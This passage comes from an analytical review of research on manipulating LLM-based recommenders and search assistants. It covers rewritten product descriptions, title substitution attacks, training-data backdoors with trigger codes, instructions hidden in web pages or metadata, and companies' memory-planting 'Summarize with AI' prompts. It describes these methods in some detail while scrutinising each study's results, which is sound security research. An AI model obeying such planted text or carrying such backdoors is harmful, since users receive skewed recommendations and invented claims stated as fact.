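In the May 2025 study, Nazary and colleagues had an LLM rewrite film descriptions under the edit and similarity limits described earlier. The rewrites used emotive words, phrases borrowed from films of the opposite popularity class, or both. The retriever sent 50 films to the re-ranker, and the final list had 20. The re-ranker also read a user profile, generated either from a template or by an LLM.

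The table gives the average rank of the target films, where 1 is the top of the list. Promotion should lower the number and demotion should raise it.

| Goal | Stage | Encoder | No edit | Emotive | Borrowed phrases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | Retrieval | OpenAI | 31.53 | 28.65 | 28.54 | 25.16 |
| Promote | Retrieval | Sentence Transformer | 21.01 | 33.00 | 29.23 | 32.16 |
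| Promote | Final, LLM profile | OpenAI | 7.00 | 8.25 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| Promote | Final, LLM profile | Sentence Transformer | 5.27 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 7.50 |
| Promote | Final, template | OpenAI | 6.50 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 5.89 |
| Promote | Final, template | Sentence Transformer | 4.92 | 8.50 | 7.33 | 1.00 |
| Demote | Retrieval | OpenAI | 25.56 | 22.80 | 24.66 | 20.60 |
| Demote | Retrieval | Sentence Transformer | 26.99 | 21.69 | 25.13 | 25.91 |
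| Demote | Final, LLM profile | OpenAI | 5.72 | 4.95 | 5.87 | 5.44 |
| Demote | Final, LLM profile | Sentence Transformer | 4.95 | 4.40 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Demote | Final, template | OpenAI | 5.65 | 5.53 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Demote | Final, template | Sentence Transformer | 4.96 | 4.57 | 4.67 | 5.00 |

By this measure, promotion worked in eight of nine cases with the OpenAI model but only one of nine with the Sentence Transformer. Demotion worked in two of 18 cases, lowering the films by 0.15 and 0.04 places, and in the other 16 the films moved up.

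Nazary and colleagues nevertheless present demotion as a success and write that combined edits produced the largest rank changes. The largest change from a combined edit moved a film's rank from 25.56 to 20.60, which promoted a film the attacker wanted to demote.

They also suggest that the OpenAI pipeline was more sensitive because generative re-ranking amplifies the effect of subtle wording. But the two models already differed before re-ranking. At retrieval, the promotional edits raised films three to six places with OpenAI's model and lowered them eight to twelve with the Sentence Transformer, so the encoder is a more likely cause. It is also unclear which models were used together, since the setup describes a Sentence Transformer retriever feeding an OpenAI re-ranker, while the results compare the two as alternatives.

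The attacks changed overall nDCG little in most cases, but in one demotion test recall fell from 0.0972 to 0.0740, a 24% loss that an operator who tracked recall might notice. The claim that the attacks leave overall accuracy mostly intact is therefore only partly right.

### What an average rank leaves out

The average ranks probably cover only the lists in which a target film appeared. This group used a version of MovieLens with 9,724 films, so an obscure film's average position across all users should be in the hundreds or thousands. An average of 31.53 makes sense only if it excludes every user for whom the film missed the top 50.

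An average of this kind can improve while the film loses exposure. Suppose a film ranks 10th, 30th and 44th on three users' lists and appears on no others, for an average of 28. If an edit removes it from the second and third lists, its average improves to 10 even though it has lost two of its three appearances. The average can also get worse when a film gains exposure by entering new lists near the bottom. The demotion edits may therefore have removed films from some lists without the table showing it.

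*A Resource for Studying Textual Poisoning Attacks against Embedding-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports the missing figure, which is how often target films appeared near the top of users' lists. The study tested 120 users. It added a third encoder, based on Meta's LLaMA3, and a fourth edit, called a trigger, which copies a phrase word for word into the description.

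The study's figures confirm how its averages are calculated. Almost all the promotion rates for the final lists match whole-number counts out of 4,560, which would be 38 target films for each of the 120 users. For example, with the Sentence Transformer and no edit, the rate of 0.00373 would be 17 appearances, and the average rank of 3.9412 matches 67 divided by 17.

With LLaMA3, emotive edits meant to promote films improved their average final rank from 6.57 to 4.53, which the paper marks as a success. But the films appeared less often after the edits, 15 times instead of 23.

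Appearance counts give a clearer test than average ranks. The next table shows how often each attack changed the appearance rate in the intended direction. Each cell covers four kinds of edit, measured at retrieval and in the final lists under both kinds of user profile.

| Encoder | Promotion raised the rate | Demotion lowered the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Transformer | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
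| OpenAI | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| LLaMA3 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

The two encoders in the May study show the same pattern as before. Promotion usually worked with OpenAI's model and usually failed with the Sentence Transformer, and demotion mostly failed with both. But the twelve results in a cell are not independent, because all four edits share the same baselines. With OpenAI's model, the unedited long-tail films appeared in the final lists only six times under one profile type and twice under the other. If those baselines were low by chance, almost any edit would have looked like a successful promotion.

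Demotion was clearest with LLaMA3, where emotive edits cut the rate at which popular films appeared in the final lists from 0.0161 to 0.0025 with template profiles. Combined and trigger edits also lowered the rate substantially, while borrowed phrases raised it. But LLaMA3 was the weakest retriever of the three, with a baseline recall of 0.0365 compared with 0.0771 and 0.0783 for the others, so an operator would have little reason to choose it.

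Some attacks on LLaMA3 also succeed at retrieval but fail at re-ranking. All four promotional edits raised the films' appearance rate at retrieval, from 0.0081 to between 0.0138 and 0.0211. In the final lists, only the trigger edit kept a gain (0.0050 to 0.0083 with template profiles). The other three made the films appear less often than they did with no edit. Nazary and colleagues describe LLaMA3 as vulnerable at both stages, but among the promotional edits, only the trigger edit worked at both.

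Accuracy figures from the follow-up cast doubt on all of these comparisons. With OpenAI's model, emotive edits to long-tail films raised the retriever's overall recall by 30%, from 0.0783 to 0.1020. Editing a few dozen rarely recommended films could hardly have caused that. Something else probably changed between the baseline and the attacked runs, such as the sample of users or the text of the other films, and it could have affected the target films' results too.

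None of the three studies reports confidence intervals, and all three give results only for small MovieLens samples. Nazary and colleagues mention tests on other datasets but do not report the results.

### Tests by other groups

An earlier study, *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024), offers better evidence that a seller can promote an item by rewriting its description, although the recommenders it tested had no LLM re-ranker. These recommenders combine an embedding of each item's description with what they have learned from users' behaviour. The attacker could edit only the target items, a random 1% of the catalogue.

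Oh and colleagues trained a small language model to write descriptions that the recommender would score highly. They first trained it on the catalogue's own descriptions, then added a second objective:

$$L=\sum_{u,i}\max\big(R_u-s(u,i)+\lambda,\;0\big)$$

Here $s(u,i)$ is the recommender's score for target item $i$ and user $u$, $R_u$ is the highest score this user gets for any item, and $\lambda$ is a margin of 0.01. If a user's best item scores 4.80 and the target scores 4.20, the loss is 0.61. The loss reaches zero once the target beats the best item by the margin, so users who would already see the target first don't affect the training.

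The table shows the average rank of target items on HybridMF, one of the four recommenders in the study. In the third row, the attacker could not read the recommender's parameters and trained against an imitation of it.

| Description | MovieLens | Amazon books | Amazon electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 118.4 | 542.5 | 871.6 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4, no optimisation | 107.3 | 579.4 | 760.8 |
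| Optimised on an imitation | 92.4 | 385.0 | 726.5 |
| Optimised on the real recommender | 73.9 | 366.0 | 539.9 |

Optimised text worked on all three datasets. GPT-4 rewrites gave smaller gains on two and made items in the third, the book data, harder to find. Oh and colleagues averaged each result over three runs, tested it for statistical significance, and calculated ranks across all users. They also checked accuracy on the book data, where the recommender's prediction error was 0.76821 without the attack and 0.76816 with it. Such a small difference is to be expected when 1% of items are edited, and it makes the 30% jump in recall in the Bari follow-up look even stranger.

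Randomly chosen items should rank about 1,000th on average among the 2,000 films in their MovieLens data, so a starting rank of 118.4 suggests that they ranked targets within a smaller pool.

The effect also depended on how much the recommender relied on text. On Amazon books, optimised descriptions improved the average rank by 33% with HybridMF but by only 6% with FDSA, which depends mostly on item identifiers.

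*Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested recommenders in which an LLM keeps a written memory of each item and updates it as users interact with the item. The experiments used three Amazon datasets and GPT-3.5-turbo. The target was always one of ten candidates, so they did not test retrieval.

Ordinary LLM rewriting of the description gave mixed results. In the basic version of the recommender, it raised the share of targets in the top three from 16% to 26% for CDs and from 9% to 16% for office products, but lowered it from 11% to 8% for musical instruments. With just under 100 cases per dataset, the drop for musical instruments is about three items.

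A stronger attack combined promotional text with instructions meant to stop the item's memory from updating. It raised the share of target items ranked first from 5% to 40% for CDs, from 3% to 24% for office products and from 4% to 23% for instruments. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results of ordinary rewriting attacks partly to these memory updates, which can distort a planted description before the recommender uses it. Systems that regularly rewrite item text may therefore weaken simple attacks, even if their operators didn't intend the rewriting as a defence.

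No independent group appears to have repeated the Bari experiments. For *GuardAgent* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues collected edits made with seven attack methods, none from the Bari studies, on Amazon and Yelp data. They kept only successful edits, to train and test a detector, so their data cannot show how often such edits work. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) pairs rewritten titles with invented viewing or buying sequences, so its combined attack does not isolate the effect of the text.

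## What changes when the recommender is trained on the altered text?

When an operator trains a recommender on item text, an edit to that text changes what the model reads at recommendation time and may also change the model's weights after the next training run. Fake profiles then become more useful to an attacker, because invented purchases can put the altered text into the training data. The measured effects range from near-total control over the model's choice to about a dozen extra users out of 40,000.

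### How a recommender learns from titles and purchases

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of one task. To make an example, the operator writes a user's past purchases as a list of titles, often adds a pool of candidate items, and uses the title of the next purchase as the correct answer. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, give the loss for one example as

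$$L=-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|}\log p(Y_t\mid X,Y_{<t})$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the answer and $Y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. Suppose the answer is a two-token title, and the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 1.50. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.31. The model is now more likely to write this title after this history, and probably after similar histories too.

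Other recommenders use the same data differently. TALLRec trains a language model to answer yes or no when asked whether a user would enjoy a given item. RecFormer turns titles into embeddings and ranks the whole catalogue.

Suppose a seller renames a lamp that 200 people have bought. The new title affects recommendations as soon as the system reads it. If the operator builds training examples from the current catalogue, the next training run will also use the new title in all 200 buyers' histories, even though they bought the lamp under an earlier name. If nobody had bought the lamp, it would not appear in the training examples, either in a buyer's history or as the correct answer, so its title could hardly affect the weights unless fake purchases added such examples.

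### Editing titles after training

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe their work in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* as the first attack on LLM-based recommenders. They changed only item titles, and only after the models were trained. They attacked four recommenders (RecFormer, TALLRec, P5 and CoLLM) using Amazon data on beauty products, toys and sports goods, and targeted a random 10% of items.

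The strongest attacks tested searched for a better title by trial and error. One of them, TextFooler, finds the words that most affect the recommender's output, tries near-synonyms for each, and keeps the swaps that help the target. The table shows exposure on the Beauty data, measured as the share of users who had the target in their top 50. The first column appears to show RecFormer's public version, and the second shows a version fine-tuned on that data.

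| Change to the title | Public version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00458 | 0.00432 |
| Praise words added at the end | 0.00389 | 0.00390 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.00583 | 0.00356 |
| Typos, found by search | 0.02134 | 0.01348 |
| Word substitution, found by search | 0.02844 | 0.01886 |

Word substitution multiplied exposure by six on the public version, using about 104 queries per item, while praise words lowered exposure by 15%. Enthusiastic titles therefore do not necessarily get more exposure. Word substitution worked because the queries tested which words raised exposure on this particular model.

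The fine-tuned version better represents a real system, since its recommendations were more than twice as accurate by nDCG. Fine-tuning on unaltered text also made it harder to attack, although word substitution still multiplied exposure by 4.4.

For each query, Zhang and colleagues estimated exposure on a random 10% of users. That is about 2,200 people for Beauty, so 104 queries could mean reading some 230,000 recommendation lists. A seller sees almost none of these lists, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial recommender this way would be difficult.

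The gains probably could not all occur at once. If each of the roughly 1,210 targets appeared in 2.8% of lists, they would fill an average of 34 of the 50 places in each user's list, up from 5.5 before the attack. Yet nDCG fell by only 3%. Either the edited items almost all ranked below tenth place, or the researchers measured each item's exposure while leaving the other titles unaltered.

The edits were also easier to notice than the word "stealthy" implies. In one example, the search changed "smart tablet" to "canny table" in a toy's text. This raised the toy's exposure tenfold, but a shopper would notice the odd wording.

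Word substitution also worked on the other recommenders. TALLRec's predicted probability that a user would like a target beauty product rose from 0.06 to 0.17, and CoLLM's rose from 0.23 to 0.39. TALLRec was a poor recommender in these tests, with an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The detailed results for P5 and CoLLM are identical to the last digit, so one set must be a misprint. The CoLLM figures above come from a separate comparison.

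Titles altered to work on one recommender helped on another only if both used the same underlying language model. TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA, and titles optimised on CoLLM raised TALLRec's predicted probability for beauty products from 0.16 to 0.21. Titles optimised on TALLRec cut exposure by 72% on RecFormer, which uses a different model.

Fake user profiles did little to promote the target items on RecFormer. On Beauty, the targets' exposure was 0.00449 without fake users and fell to between 0.00402 and 0.00430 with the four methods of generating them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's reliance on text, but there may also have been too few fake users. The main test on toys appears to have used 100 fake users for about 1,190 targets (10% of the catalogue), so each would have had to promote about a dozen. With 1,000 fake users, exposure rose by 14% and nDCG fell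 by 7%. On TALLRec the effects were erratic. For beauty products, one method raised the predicted probability by half and another cut it by 95%.

### Recommenders that know items only by their text

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, put altered text into the training data of four "ID-free" recommenders, which represent each item by its text alone and learn no separate vector for its identifier. Such systems can recommend a new product immediately, but their only information about it comes from the seller's text.

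The TextSimu attack makes an unpopular item's text resemble that of popular items. It finds the 50 popular items whose text is closest to the target's and extracts 20 keywords from them. Five copies of an LLM, each with a different sales persona, rewrite the target's text using these keywords and the closest popular item's text as an example. The LLM then merges the five drafts into one. The attacker submits the merged text to the recommender and checks whether the item is recommended more often. The five LLM copies then revise the text over several rounds.

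In one example, the rewritten description of an ordinary lavender soap calls it "handcrafted" and adds a milling process taken from the listing of a French luxury soap. TextSimu prompts the LLM to imitate popular items but does not check whether the borrowed claims are true of the target.

The table shows how often targets reached the top 50 on Beauty.

| Attack | MoRec | ZESRec | UnisRec | RecFormer |
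|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Text copied from a random item | 0.22% | 0.34% | 0.46% | 0.64% |
| Zhang and colleagues' search | 0.46% | 0.68% | 1.03% | 2.94% |
| Oh and colleagues' trained rewriter | 0.87% | 0.97% | 3.14% | 5.88% |
| TextSimu | 2.81% | 3.15% | 5.11% | 7.42% |
| TextSimu with random fake profiles | 3.37% | 4.41% | 7.91% | 9.89% |

TextSimu was the strongest attack on every recommender, and it worked better the more a recommender relied on text. It did not need a strong model to do the rewriting, since targets still reached 6.43% on RecFormer with Gemma-2B, a small open model. The second-best attack was the rewriter that Oh and colleagues had trained to raise recommendation scores, so a second research group has now found that their rewriter works.

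Wang and colleagues argue that TextFooler fails because its edits are small, and these recommenders smooth out small changes when they process the text further after encoding it. But Zhang and colleagues' attack also makes small edits, and it got items into 25 times as many lists as TextFooler did on RecFormer. Its advantage seems to come from testing each change against the recommender. TextFooler was designed to make classifiers give wrong answers, not to promote items.

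Adding fake profiles raised TextSimu's hit rate by a fifth to a half, depending on the recommender. Wang and colleagues consider fake profiles too expensive once they exceed 0.1% of users, but in their Beauty data 0.1% is only 14 accounts.

These data are also unusually sparse, with 20,663 purchases by 13,952 users, or about 1.5 each. A recommender can learn little about a user's taste from one or two purchases, so the text probably matters more here than it would on a platform with more purchases per user. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from training, because Wang and colleagues don't report testing a model trained on unaltered text with the altered text as input. That test would show how much effect the altered input has without altered training data.

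### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that training builds into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes recommender backdoors in which a trigger in an item's description makes the model recommend that item whatever the user's preferences. The trigger can be a short, meaningless code, because the model learns how to respond to it from the training examples.

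Ning and colleagues built such a backdoor with an attack called BadRec. They added a trigger to the titles of several items and created fake users who bought those items. Each fake user's earlier purchases were random or copied from a real user, so the only pattern shared by all the fake examples was that the next purchase had the trigger in its title. These examples made up 1% of the training data for LLaRA, a recommender that combines titles with learned item vectors.

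The next table shows results for music recommendations from LastFM, where the backdoor's trigger was a short code at the end of an item's title. To test the backdoor, the researchers added the code to the title of one randomly chosen candidate.

| Training data | No code: model picks the right item | Code on one item: model picks that item |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 47.5% | 7.4% |
| 1% fake examples | 50.4% | 99.2% |

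The code had almost no effect until the model had trained on it. Poisoning raised the success rate from about 7% to about 99%, which matches 9 and 121 successes out of 122. Across three datasets, three kinds of trigger and two positions in the title, the poisoned models picked the marked item between 95.7% and 100% of the time. Accuracy on unmarked items did not fall noticeably, so accuracy checks would miss this attack too.

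Restoring the honest titles would stop the attack for those items, but the model would still respond to the trigger code. Anyone who knew the code could add it to another listing until the operator retrained the model on clean data. Ning and colleagues imagine an employee who plants a backdoor and sells the code to merchants. They also trained P-Scanner to detect such triggers, and found that rewriting every title disrupts some of them.

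The attack would be harder for an outside seller. On a platform with ten million training examples, poisoning 1% would take about 100,000 fake ones, and Ning and colleagues did not test smaller shares on LLaRA. Their attack on TALLRec used one poisoned example, but that was 6% of the 16 training examples.

The BadRec tests also skipped retrieval, since the marked item was always among the candidates. A short code that means nothing to the retriever would do little to get an item onto more candidate lists.

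### Rewritten titles with fake purchases

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* describes PUDA, an attack by an outsider who can see neither the recommender's model nor its prompt. The attacker can see 20% of the purchase data, query the recommender a limited number of times, and create fake accounts equal in number to 2% of its users.

PUDA first guesses the recommender's prompt. GPT-4o is given examples of purchase histories and generates instructions that could have produced them. The attack tests each instruction on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then combines and varies the best ones until their scores stop improving. The attacker then trains this small model to imitate the real recommender, using the visible purchases and the recommender's outputs for slightly altered histories.

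Next, GPT-4o rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items and of items that the imitation often recommends. The new title is supposed to stay close to the original in meaning and wording. One measure of similarity in wording is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the total number of distinct words across both. For beauty products, this ratio should be at least 0.7.

The published example, an eyebrow pencil, seems to miss that limit. The original and new titles share five words out of about twelve, which gives 0.42. This can happen because the method keeps its best attempt when it runs out of tries. The new title also adds the pencil's weight and a claim that it is long-wearing.

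Finally, PUDA generates fake purchase histories. Each starts with a popular item, and the attack then repeatedly adds whichever candidate makes the history look most like real ones. The candidates include the target items, but the selection formula does not require any of them to be selected. It is therefore unclear how often the targets appear in the fake histories, although their frequency should matter a great deal for training.

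The researchers trained the victim, a Llama model with three billion parameters, on the altered titles and fake purchases. They targeted five of the least popular items in each dataset. The table gives hit rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Beauty, top 10 | Beauty, top 50 | Goodreads, top 50 | Steam, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0105 | 0.0317 | 0 | 0.0843 |
| Word substitution | 0.0079 | 0.0159 | 0.0587 | 0.1055 |
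| Word substitution, random fake users | 0.0080 | 0.0238 | 0.0563 | 0.1160 |
| Typos | 0.0199 | 0.0318 | 0.0187 | 0.1266 |
| Typos, random fake users | 0.0318 | 0.0450 | 0.0375 | 0.1300 |
| Punctuation | 0.0159 | 0.0238 | 0.0657 | 0.1265 |
| Punctuation, random fake users | 0.0159 | 0.0318 | 0.0552 | 0.1470 |
| PUDA | 0.0405 | 0.0927 | 0.0657 | 0.1635 |

PUDA roughly quadrupled the top-10 hit rate on Beauty, but only from about four of the 40,226 users to about sixteen. To gain those twelve users, the attacker would have created around 800 fake accounts. On Goodreads, no attack got a target into any user's top ten.

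On Goodreads, adding punctuation to the title matched PUDA's top-50 hit rate without any fake users, although the paper describes PUDA as the strongest attack on all three datasets. Both rates correspond to about four users out of 6,031, so even a real difference between the attacks would be hard to detect there. On Beauty, PUDA's nDCG of 0.0408% is slightly higher than its hit rate, which is impossible if both figures cover the same lists.

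Fake users usually helped the attacks on Beauty and Steam, but not consistently on Goodreads. The main results don't include PUDA's titles without fake users, so it is harder to tell how much of its gain comes from the titles. PUDA also designed its fake users' histories with its imitation of the victim recommender, while the other attacks used random ones. The word-substitution and typo attacks both improved on all three datasets when given PUDA's histories, so part of PUDA's lead over them comes from the histories.

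### Why did text edits alone do so much more in the earlier tests?

Raw hit rates are hard to compare across these studies because the catalogues differ in size. In a list of 50, the average item has a hit rate of 50 divided by the number of items. The table uses this as a common baseline for the three versions of the Beauty data.

| Attack and recommender | Average item | Targets before | Targets after |
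|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, word substitution on fine-tuned RecFormer | 0.41% | 0.43% | 1.89% |
| The same group's search, rerun by Wang and colleagues on RecFormer | 0.54% | not given | 2.94% |
| TextSimu on RecFormer | 0.54% | not given | 7.42% |
| Word substitution alone in the PUDA tests | 0.092% | 0.032% | 0.016% |
| PUDA | 0.092% | 0.032% | 0.093% |

Zhang and colleagues made items of average visibility more than four times as visible as average. PUDA raised its target items from well below average visibility to average. If its hit rate counts every user who saw at least one of the five targets, each individual target remained below average.

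The choice of targets explains some of this gap, but probably not most of it. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the 150 least popular beauty products, word substitution raised the products' exposure by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the 150 most popular. The unpopular products still gained far more than any target in the PUDA tests.

Retraining does not necessarily cancel an edit either. When Wang and colleagues trained RecFormer on altered text, Zhang and colleagues' attack still put targets in 2.94% of lists. Retraining might matter more in the PUDA tests because the targets had so few buyers. The researchers removed items with fewer than five interactions, so the least popular remaining items probably had about five each. Among 353,989 interactions, five such items give the model almost no examples to learn their new titles from.

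Searching for edits directly against the victim model seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues kept the edits that worked on their target model, and those edits lost their effect on a recommender with a different language model. The PUDA tests used Zhang and colleagues' published code for the text attacks, but the PUDA paper does not specify which model the search queried. If it queried the small imitation model, the edits had to transfer to a larger one and probably lost some of their effect.

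The recommenders also differ in how they use text. RecFormer compares embeddings of titles, so changing a title directly changes the item's score for every user. The recommender that PUDA attacks generates recommendations from purchase histories, and a rarely bought item seldom appears in the histories it learned from. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the type of recommender matters, since TextSimu reached 7.42% of lists on RecFormer but only 2.81% on MoRec, which relies less on text. None of these studies varied the recommender, targets, search and training one at a time, so it remains uncertain how much each contributes.

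## Is item text being manipulated on real platforms?

Researchers have used altered text to move products higher in commercial assistants' answers, and companies have tried to plant recommendations in them. Neither proves that a seller has poisoned an item's listing on a real platform and gained from it. The evidence for that is weaker and rests largely on the fact that sellers could profit from it.

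### Tests on live search assistants

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity, which search the web and summarise the results with a language model. The researchers put up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets. Some pages carried an instruction to the assistant, which could be hidden from human visitors in tiny white text.

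Between two similar invented cameras, Bing recommended the one with the instruction 2.5 times as often as the other. When the invented cameras were compared with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented ones 34.0% of the time without the instruction and 59.4% of the time with it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

The invented pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find them, so the researchers told the assistants which site to search. In one test without this help, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. The footnote influenced both assistants' answers about the laboratory, and they often failed to cite the laboratory's main website. However, the GitHub page already ranked near the top for that query, whereas a new seller's page would not.

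The part of this study closest to item metadata concerned plugins, which are tools that a language model chooses by reading their developers' descriptions. Some altered descriptions raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Wildly exaggerated claims worked even without an instruction to the model, while mild praise had no such effect.

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) copied real manufacturers' product pages in 50 categories, with eight brands in each, and tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category. They developed the inserted instructions on GPT-4 Turbo with a version of TAP, then put the altered pages online and gave the addresses to Perplexity's Sonar Large Online model. The targeted products rose 2.89 places on average, or about 54% of the distance to the top, compared with 5.00 places on GPT-4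 Turbo.

Pfrommer and colleagues call this test end-to-end, but Perplexity did not have to find the pages itself. They also repeated each instruction 15 times per page, and that much repetition would be hard to hide in a short product listing. Both studies tested systems that are now old, and Microsoft told Nestaas and colleagues in 2024 that it was building further protections.

### One edited page among many

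In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with requests such as the top five restaurants in a city. They fetched real pages with Anthropic's web tools and stored the text, then edited one page and gave the whole set back to the model in the same order. An attacking LLM wrote each edit, read the resulting recommendations, and tried again up to 20 times.

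The experiment used four requests and two models. In seven of the eight combinations, the model's original answer did not include the target business. Edits put the target first in 62 of 124 trials, while it never came first in 160 reruns with unedited pages. In fresh sessions, the successful edits put the target first again in 94% of runs on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet.

The overall success rate of 50% is somewhat inflated, because a quarter of the trials used only eight techniques that had done well earlier. In the trials that used all 23 techniques, the rate was 61% on Haiku and 26% on Sonnet. None of these Sonnet trials succeeded on the first attempt, so a business would probably need to test its text repeatedly.

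The next table covers the trials with all 23 techniques. Its metadata lines are tags that describe a web page and that browsers don't display.

| Edit | Trials | Reached first place |
|---|---|---|
| Claims or ranked lists in visible text | 12 | 83% |
| Claims or ranked lists in metadata lines | 16 | 56% |
| The same, written in character codes | 16 | 50% |
| Text in Base64, an encoding people can't easily read | 16 | 38% |
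| Text in link titles and image descriptions | 20 | 25% |
| Instructions in visible text | 12 | 17% |

Instructions were much less successful than claims, although Qian and colleagues had found that instructions almost always worked on GPT-4.1-mini. Sonnet sometimes recognised an instruction as planted and identified the page it came from. This suggests that some newer models resist instructions better, but the tasks differ and the visible-text comparison used two groups of twelve trials.

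One attack promoted a wildlife-tour operator through the operator's own website. The attacking LLM put an invented review score and number of reviews into the page's link titles, along with comparisons to named rivals. Sonnet attributed the figures to the business when the operator reached second place, with phrases such as "claiming to be", but stated them as fact when the operator reached first.

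The researchers edited the target's own page only for the tour request. For the other three, they edited an independent blog or guide, which a business would have to control or persuade someone to change. They also replayed stored pages, so the results don't show whether an edited page would still turn up in a live search.

### Rewritten descriptions and AI shopping agents

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary seller behaviour in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a mock shop displaying eight products copied from Amazon and had an AI agent choose one. After 200 purchases with the products in shuffled positions, a second model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent. This model could see the listing and how often the agent had chosen each rival. They instructed it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords, then repeated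 the 200 purchases with the same shuffles.

| Shopping agent | Average gain in share of purchases | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | Toilet paper 15.4, phone case 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | Mouse pad 21.8, office lamp 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | Phone case 23.6, toothpaste 9.0 |

The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of product-agent pairs. A seller could therefore gain a lot from one rewrite but would more often gain nothing measurable.

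Allouah and colleagues also measured the effect of information outside the description. In their model of the agents' choices, a change that adds $\beta$ to a product's score turns its probability of selection $p$ into

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\beta}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a $\beta$ of 1.06, which raises a product's chance of being selected from 10% to 24.3%. From the same 10% baseline, an average rating 0.1 stars higher raises the chance to 15.4%, and a "Sponsored" label lowers it to 8.9%. Where an agent can see badges and ratings like these, an honest rewrite of a product's text competes with other strong influences on the agent's choice.

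The mock shop had no retrieval stage and no record of the user's tastes. Any gain might also be short-lived. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted between products even though the listings had not changed.

### What companies have done

The clearest evidence of intent comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts that 31 real businesses used to try to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's website. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the tools for making these buttons are free.

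This differs from metadata poisoning because the prompt enters through a link that the user clicks, and the text of the company's products stays the same. The prompt may then affect that user's later conversations. The user could undo it by deleting the memory, but restoring a shop's listing would not help. Microsoft does not report how often the prompts changed a recommendation, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

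Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for instructions to AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had placed 81% of these. Another 18% were in material that other people had supplied to a platform, a category that includes job postings and marketplace listings.

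Many of these instructions were not promotional. Of the 15,387 confirmed across the crawl and two smaller sources, about 1,500 aimed to manipulate reputations, while others tried to stop AI systems from using a site's content or to identify bots. The instructions also had little effect in tests that asked 13 models to summarise pages. Compliance peaked at 8% when a smaller model received plain text, and stayed between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was kept.

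The crawl probably misses the more effective kind of manipulation. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, so their count would not include an invented review or a false claim to be a city's top-rated hotel.

Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, provides the best evidence on listings themselves. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million of them. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each product, and the researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict those decisions with and without the listing text. The information in a listing is

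$$\log_2\frac{p(\text{decision}\mid\text{listing})}{p(\text{decision})}$$

If the model gives the actual decision a probability of 50% without the text and 80% with it, the listing contains 0.68 bits of information about the decision. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the average rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. If the prediction without the text stayed equally good, this rise would increase the probability the model gives the actual decision by about a tenth, for example from 70% to 77%.

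Frey and Ethayarajh found no such rise in a comparison set of regulated text and report that LLM-assisted writing cannot explain the rise in the listings. Human readers got little or no extra information from the newer listings. Listings with more machine-usable information also had more reviews, a rough measure of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

This doesn't show that sellers were trying to influence AI. More information makes the model's decision easier to predict, but that decision may be to reject the product. The first rise also came before ChatGPT could read live listings. A second rise in late 2024 fits the explanation better because it coincided with the release of ChatGPT Search, which could read them.

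None of these three investigations links a particular seller's altered listing to a higher rank in a deployed recommender. Confirming such a link would require the listing's text and rankings from before and after the edit, and usually only the platform has all of these.

### Rufus, ChatGPT and the incentive to try

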